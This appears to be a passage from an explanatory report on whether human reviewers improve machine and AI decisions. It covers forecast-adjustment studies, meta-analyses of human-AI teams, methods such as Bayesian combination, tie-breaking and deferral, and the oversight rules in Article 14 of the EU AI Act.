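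Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain (a food maker, a medicine maker, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer). At each company, a program forecast demand for every product, and staff could then change the forecasts. Staff at the food company changed 91% of them.

At the three manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, breaks the results down by the direction and size of the adjustment. The "smaller half" contains adjustments below the median size for that company and direction.

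| Manufacturers' adjustments | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, smaller half | 55% | 63% |
| Right direction, larger half | 74% | 79% |
| Average error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |

Small upward changes to forecasts were in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, while large changes did much better. Fildes and Goodwin explain that making a large change takes nerve, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have reliable information, such as news of a promotion. They suspect that many small changes merely show that someone has looked at the forecast. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before people get tired.

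Downward changes were more successful than upward ones. Judging by the medians, the typical upward change helped a little, but a minority overshot so badly that the average error rose. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

Part of this difference comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. On that measure, a forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. If 50 units sell, a forecast of 0 has an error of 100% and a forecast of 200 has an error of 300%. But upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones (34% against 28%), and that comparison does not depend on the size of the errors.

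Banning upward changes would have improved accuracy by about 9 points across all the adjusted forecasts, instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin put the gain at over 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts that staff adjusted downwards. They consider a complete ban unrealistic.

The retailer's results looked much worse, with upward changes raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating the stock needed to cover almost any level of demand, an amount meant to exceed expected sales. Before an organisation judges its reviewers, it must check that they and the machine are estimating the same thing.

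More recent studies have found much the same pattern. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the program lacked. They more often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues.

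Replacing older statistical methods with AI has not made the adjustments more valuable. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) examined planners' changes in a set of 30 million AI forecasts from a large European retailer. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account by the university where the study began, reports that on average the changes did not improve accuracy, and that optimism again made forecasts worse. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving to AI forecasts. Managers reacted more strongly to the AI's errors than to the older system's, and made larger adjustments when the AI performed badly.

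The most favourable result comes from *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. Merchants who could override the forecasts that fed an inventory program earned 4.92% more profit on average than the program did without them. This does not show that the overrides made the forecasts more accurate, because a merchant who orders one more of a rarely needed part may make the forecast less accurate and still avoid losing a valuable sale.

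### What this means for a rule that allows only small changes

In these companies, the smallest changes helped least. A rule that allows only small changes would keep them and block the larger corrections that rest on real information. Half of the manufacturers' upward changes were larger than 20%, and half of the downward ones were larger than 14%, so a 10% cap would have reduced most of them.

The cap would also have restrained the optimists. The table shows two invented products, each with a statistical forecast of 1,000 units.

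| | Lost customer | Overrated promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's forecast | 600 | 1,500 |
| Forecast with a 10% cap | 900 | 1,100 |
| Actual sales | 650 | 1,150 |
| Error with no change | 350 | 150 |
| Error with the planner's forecast | 50 | 350 |
| Error with the cap | 250 | 50 |

Capping only upward changes would keep most of the benefit in both columns. It would suit companies like these, where forecasters are too optimistic about increases and fairly realistic about decreases. The company could ask forecasters to record a reason for any upward change above the cap, as Fildes and Goodwin recommend for every adjustment. None of the companies they observed recorded reasons effectively, although 69% of the firms in their survey claimed to.

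Encouraging larger adjustments would be a mistake. Large adjustments improved accuracy because people saved them for cases where they had useful information. In the laboratory, a ban on small adjustments led people to make larger ones without better reasons.

Unlike the participants in the laboratory tests of caps, the hotline workers could see information that the algorithm lacked, including the correct family histories. Some of the scores they disregarded were more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale. If the workers had been allowed to change a score by at most two points and had been required to follow the result, those families would have stayed far below the level that calls for an investigation.

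## When human and machine together beat the machine alone

In most of the studies described so far, people who saw a machine's output and made the final decision were no more accurate than the machine. Combinations that do better tend to occur where people are better at the task than the machine, or where the two make different mistakes and something other than the reviewer's reaction to a score settles their disagreements.

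### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that measured how well people and an AI did alone and together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Each comparison measures the difference, in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone in that experiment.

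| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The −0.54 is the relevant figure for an organisation whose machine outperforms its staff, because it comes from experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone. If performance follows a bell curve, a loss of that size means about 71% of people working with the AI scored below the AI's own average. Where people alone did better, the +0.46 is a gain over people alone, so the gain over the AI must have been larger.

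The overall average depends on the mix of experiments. These two results would average −0.23 if the AI did better than the human in about seven of ten comparisons. A collection with weaker AIs would have had a higher average. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance can explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

One study in the collection used the same design for three tasks (judging hotel reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds), with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, people needed the same ratio of fix rate to break rate, about 2.7, to match it. Those identifying birds exceeded that ratio, and those judging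 hotel reviews fell short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it directly.

Reviewing a classifier's output means choosing among set options, and combinations of human and machine lost accuracy on tasks of that kind. They gained on creative tasks, but that result rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task is too large to be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to support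 any conclusion.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the systems in them are much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, the combination now loses on many tasks where it used to gain, because machines have improved. Later studies have also tried having people and machines judge separately and combining their answers with a rule. Their results are more promising than the average from the earlier experiments.

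### Why the errors have to differ

Combining a person's answers with a machine's can improve accuracy only if the two make some of their mistakes on different cases. Each can then correct some of the other's mistakes, and even the less accurate of the two can contribute.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how different the errors must be. In their model, the person and the machine each have some noisy evidence for every possible label, and the noise in one may be correlated with the noise in the other. With two labels, their formula for the best possible combination can be written in terms of sensitivity (*d′*). Let *h* be the person's sensitivity, *m* the machine's and *r* the correlation. Then

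combined *d′*² = *m*² + (*h* − *rm*)² / (1 − *r*²).

The first term is the machine alone, and the second is what the person adds. The person adds nothing when *h* equals *rm*, that is, when the ratio of their sensitivity to the machine's equals the correlation between them. The table applies the formula to a machine that is right 80% of the time, on a task where the two labels are equally common.

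| Person alone | Combined, no correlation | Combined, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 84% |
| 70% | 84% | 81% |
| 60% | 81% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.4, a person who is right 63% of the time adds nothing to this machine. (Below 63%, the formula allows a tiny gain, but only by counting the person's opinion in reverse.) These figures are also upper limits, because they assume that the two sets of evidence are weighed perfectly. Reviewers who look at a score, such as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, don't weigh them perfectly.

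Steyvers and colleagues estimated real correlations by having 145 people and five image-recognition networks identify objects in 4,800 distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. So pairing a person with a network that is somewhat less accurate than they are can work better than pairing them with another person.

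In one study, a human-machine pair counted as complementary only if it beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, rather than just the machine alone. This happened only within a fairly narrow band where the person and the machine were about equally accurate. A pair outside the band may still beat one machine, but the organisation would do better to add a second machine than a person.

The result also suggests that a less accurate machine can sometimes be the better one to pair with people. Steyvers and colleagues recommend making AI advice as independent of human judgement as possible, for instance by training the system for independence. A classifier trained to imitate its reviewers would share their mistakes and leave them little to correct.

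### Combining a person's label with the machine's score

A formula can do the weighing that reviewers do badly. The person labels the case without seeing the score, and Bayes' rule combines the label with the score according to how reliable that person's labels have been. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed this method. For a statement that may be a lie,

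combined probability = *sL* / [*sL* + (1 − *s*)*T*],

where *s* is the machine's calibrated score, *L* is how often the person gives this label to lies, and *T* is how often they give it to truths.

Take the statement that scored 62, and suppose the reviewer says "truthful". A skilled reviewer might say this about 30% of lies and 80% of truths. The combined probability of a lie is then

0.62 × 0.30 / (0.62 × 0.30 + 0.38 × 0.80) = 38%,

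so the label changes to "truthful". The unaided judges in the slider experiment called 76% of lies and 78% of truths truthful. With their record, the same answer gives a combined probability of 61%, and the label stays "lie". The formula has almost ignored them, which is right, because their answers carried almost no information.

The formula uses each reviewer's record to determine which cases that reviewer may decide, whereas a 10-point cap gives every reviewer the same limits. If the skilled reviewer also says "lie" for 70% of lies and 20% of truths, they decide every case with a score between about 22 and 73, and the machine decides the rest. The judges from the slider experiment would decide only cases with scores between about 48 and 51.

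Combining a person's judgment with the machine's works this way only if the machine supplies a probability. If each supplies only a label, a weighted vote always follows the one with the larger weight, so it can't be more accurate than the better of the two. With a probability, the vote can follow the machine when it is confident and the person when it is not.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two collections of photographs. The table shows error rates for one classifier on each.

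| Photographs | Classifier alone | Person alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday images | 6.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Distorted images | 11.1% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

In one case, a person mistook a bear for a dog. The classifier gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%, and the combined answer was "bear", at 74%. As few as ten images with known answers were enough to make the combination more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone, because the method starts with reasonable assumptions about how accurate people are and how overconfident classifiers usually are.

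Asking people how sure they are helps further. On the most distorted images in the later experiment, combining only the person's and the machine's labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding each one's confidence and a record of which objects each tended to confuse raised accuracy to 74.8%, with the machine's confidence contributing most.

The method depends on calibrated scores. If the classifier is overconfident, the formula gives its score too much weight and the combination becomes little better than the machine alone, while an underconfident classifier leads the formula to give the person's answer too much weight. The method also assumes that, among cases with the same true label, the person's answer is independent of the score. A reviewer who has already seen the score breaks this assumption, and the formula then counts the machine's evidence twice. The same problem occurs when reviewers rely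 on the same clue as the machine, even if they haven't seen the score.

Photographs of animals and vehicles are also an easy test, since ordinary people recognise them well and an organisation can check the answers. A bail court cannot easily measure how often its judges wrongly detain people, so it would struggle to supply *L* and *T*. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that reviewers whose answers are just fed into a formula may lose trust in the system and stop trying, which would make their past record a poor guide to their present accuracy.

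### A second person to break ties

A simpler arrangement needs no record of past accuracy. One person and the machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give its accuracy as

*p*²(1 − *a*) + *pa* + (1 − *p*)*pa*,

where *p* is the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the machine, and all three make independent errors.

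Fix and break rates show when this beats the machine alone. The machine loses only if both people disagree with it. With two labels, the arrangement therefore has a fix rate of *p*² and a break rate of (1 − *p*)². It improves on the machine if

*p*² / (1 − *p*)² > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If people are right 70% of the time, the fix rate is 49% and the break rate is 9%, a ratio of 5.4, which is enough to improve on any machine that is less than about 84% accurate. If people are right 60% of the time, that limit drops to 69%. People who guess would overrule a quarter of all labels at random, which would lower a machine's accuracy from 69% to about 60%.

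Real errors are less independent than this. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, rearrest and world events, by recombining decisions that people and machines had already made. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2 to 10 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six, even for rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than people.

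*Beyond AI advice* reports more encouraging results. Berger and colleagues used ten datasets to compare the same tie-breaking rule with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and decides. Tie-breaking was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.5 points on average. It narrowed the gap where advised people had done worse than the AI and increased the gain where they had done better.

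The difference comes from how people resolve disagreements in each arrangement. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who had already formed their own opinion switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had formed their own opinion.

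| Per 100 cases | AI errors fixed | Correct AI answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the AI's answer | about 10 | about 14 |
| Separate answers and a tie-breaker | about 6 | about 6 |

By this rough count, tie-breaking was on average as accurate as the AI alone. It corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people advised by the AI did, but overturned far fewer of its correct answers. The second person was right in 71% of disputed cases where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong, so people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

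The tie-breaking rule fails where people are close to guessing. On hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time, people who saw the AI's labels with some kinds of added help did better than the rule. The rule also costs more than a single reviewer, because between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a second person. An organisation can limit that cost by having junior staff make the first decision and an expert settle disputes. When the second person was among the most accurate third, the least accurate third of first reviewers gained 17 points from the rule compared with using AI advice.

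Both studies recombined stored answers, so the tie-breakers did not know they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker would know that the machine and a colleague disagreed, and might examine the case more carefully, or might guess which answer was the machine's and be biased for or against it. Organisations that already pay for two opinions could test this cheaply. For example, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A machine could replace one of them, who would then read only the mammograms on which the machine and the other radiologist disagreed.

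### Groups of doctors and language models

The same principle can apply to larger groups. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study led by Nikolas Zöller that used more than 2,100 written case descriptions with known diagnoses. The researchers used over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models to simulate groups of people, models or both.

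Groups of models outperformed 85% of the individual professionals. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models. Adding a single model to a group of people improved the result, as did adding a single person to a group of models. When the models failed, a person often knew the answer.

The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, as we would expect. With two labels, two people who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, so they can look like a majority. If ten wrong diagnoses are equally likely, two mistaken doctors will agree only one time in ten, while doctors who are right always agree. Agreement is therefore much better evidence of a correct diagnosis than of a correct choice between "lie" and "truthful", and we cannot expect the same kind of gain from reviewing a two-label classifier's output.

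The mixed groups would lose their advantage if doctors began consulting the same models before answering, because the doctors' and models' errors would no longer differ. The study also used written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. A doctor in the room might contribute most at that stage, or make a mistake that would mislead the whole group. Getting several opinions on every case is also expensive, so the method suits difficult diagnoses better than routine sorting.

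### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Two thresholds can divide the work instead. The machine decides every case that scores below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and people decide those in between. Muric and Minton calculated how the benefit grows with the number of cases reviewed. In all their simulations it grew quickly at first and then levelled off. They also applied the method to a system that decides whether two records refer to the same thing. There, sending fewer than 3% of the pairs to people was enough for an F1 score above 0.985, and sending almost 5% raised it only to about 0.99. (F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a system either misses true matches or reports false ones.)

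These figures are optimistic. They assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Muric and Minton also had no true labels for the real system, so they calculated its F1 from its scores, assuming the scores were well calibrated.

If reviewers make mistakes, a case should go to a person only when the person is more likely than the machine to be right about it. For a calibrated score *s*, the probability that the machine is right is the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time should therefore see only cases that score between 0.3 and 0.7, even if they have time to review more.

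The classifier from the earlier example labels 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, including 120 of the 200 that score between 30 and 70. If people decide those 200 cases without seeing the score and get 70% of them (140) right, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If they get only 55% (110) right, overall accuracy falls to 89%. The gain depends on how accurate people are on the uncertain cases, which may be harder than average for people as well as for the classifier. In the lie-detection experiment, the machine was more accurate than the judges even on statements that scored between 40 and 60.

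The band can be centred on a score other than 50%. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for flagging a scan is about 9%. The machine's decisions carry the greatest expected harm at that score, so a radiologist's review is most useful there. A band from 40% to 60% would send radiologists only scans that the machine should already flag as suspicious.

Under this arrangement, nobody sees the mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence. Workers at the Allegheny County hotline would not have seen some of the faulty scores they recognised. An organisation can partly protect itself by also having people review a random sample of the high-confidence cases. If the classifier is supposed to be right on 98% of these cases and reviewers find 10 errors in 100, the scores are no longer calibrated and the thresholds need to change.

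### Human judgement as an input or a limit

People can also contribute before the machine produces its output. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues on predicting how long operations will take. As in the sales example, staff suggest only the change that their private information justifies, and their suggestion becomes an input to the model.

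The model can then learn from past cases how much such changes are worth. In the simplest version,

final forecast = machine's forecast + *k* × suggested change.

If operations ran an average of 40 minutes over the machine's forecast when staff had suggested adding 60, *k* is about two thirds. If suggestions had no relation to what happened, *k* is close to 0, so the staff can do no harm. The model could also learn separate values for increases and decreases, which would suit companies whose planners are optimistic about rising sales but fairly accurate about falling ones.

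This works for judgements that people make often and whose results the organisation records. It cannot handle a rare fact such as a broken leg, because no model can learn how much weight to give a fact from one or two cases. A value of *k* learned from ordinary suggestions would also shrink the rare suggestion that is well founded. Staff who notice that the model discounts their suggestions may also start to exaggerate them, and *k* would then be out of date.

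Chen and colleagues study a different role for people, in which a person sets a limit on what the algorithm may do. In their example, a pricing program recommends $5.10 a gallon for petrol, but the station manager caps the price at $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. The final price is the lower of the program's price and the manager's cap, in this case $5.00.

Their mathematical results are mostly discouraging for the manager. If the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as it receives more data, and the person's limit does not, the limit will usually end up blocking good decisions more than bad ones. They find three exceptions, in which the limit can help however much data there is:

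- The algorithm lacks something important, such as competitors' prices.
- It assumes the wrong kind of relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as prices rise.
- Its data contain errors.

In all three, more data of the same kind would not correct the algorithm, and the person's rule does not have the same fault. The hotline's missing records are an example of the last. A limit of this kind also takes little work, since the person sets it once and does not review each case. But it catches only extreme outputs, so a program that recommended $4.90 when the best price was $4.50 would pass the manager's test.

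### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The law also constrains some of these arrangements. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Lie detectors used by police or border authorities also count as high-risk.

The article requires the system's provider to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stop it, decide not to use it in any particular situation, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

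None of this requires a person to review every case or to see the score before forming an opinion. The article requires organisations to make overruling possible but does not specify how often it should happen. It calls for reviewers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct outputs, which caused most of the loss in accuracy in the lie-detection experiments.

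A hard cap probably does not fit Article 14 if it is the reviewer's only power. Suppose a border officer can move a score by at most 10 points and must act on the result. If the machine gives a traveller a score of 85, the officer cannot reverse the label "lie", even with a document that proves the traveller's story. Under the article, oversight should be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances, which leaves some room for argument, but an officer who can never reverse a confident output hardly has the power to override it.

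A softer cap is easier to defend. The officer could routinely adjust scores within the cap, and exceed it by giving a written reason or getting a colleague to agree. This would discourage overrides based on a vague impression without blocking those based on the document. Evidence from sales forecasting suggests that the extra step must take some effort, since forecasters who were only advised against an adjustment usually made it anyway.

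The other arrangements also need a way for a person to override the automatic result. With two thresholds, someone must be able to pull a case for review even when the classifier is confident about it. With a statistical combination, a person must be able to reject the formula's answer. Tie-breaking already comes closest to meeting this requirement because at least one person has always chosen the final answer, although the first reviewer cannot overrule the machine alone.

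When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt. The rule guards against false matches, but it also means that more true matches are missed. If each person confirms 90% of true matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81%.

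Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation has moved them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The delay does not change the oversight duty itself. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments postponed the deadlines and changed little else. Organisations can use the extra time to measure whether their reviewers' overrides make decisions more accurate.
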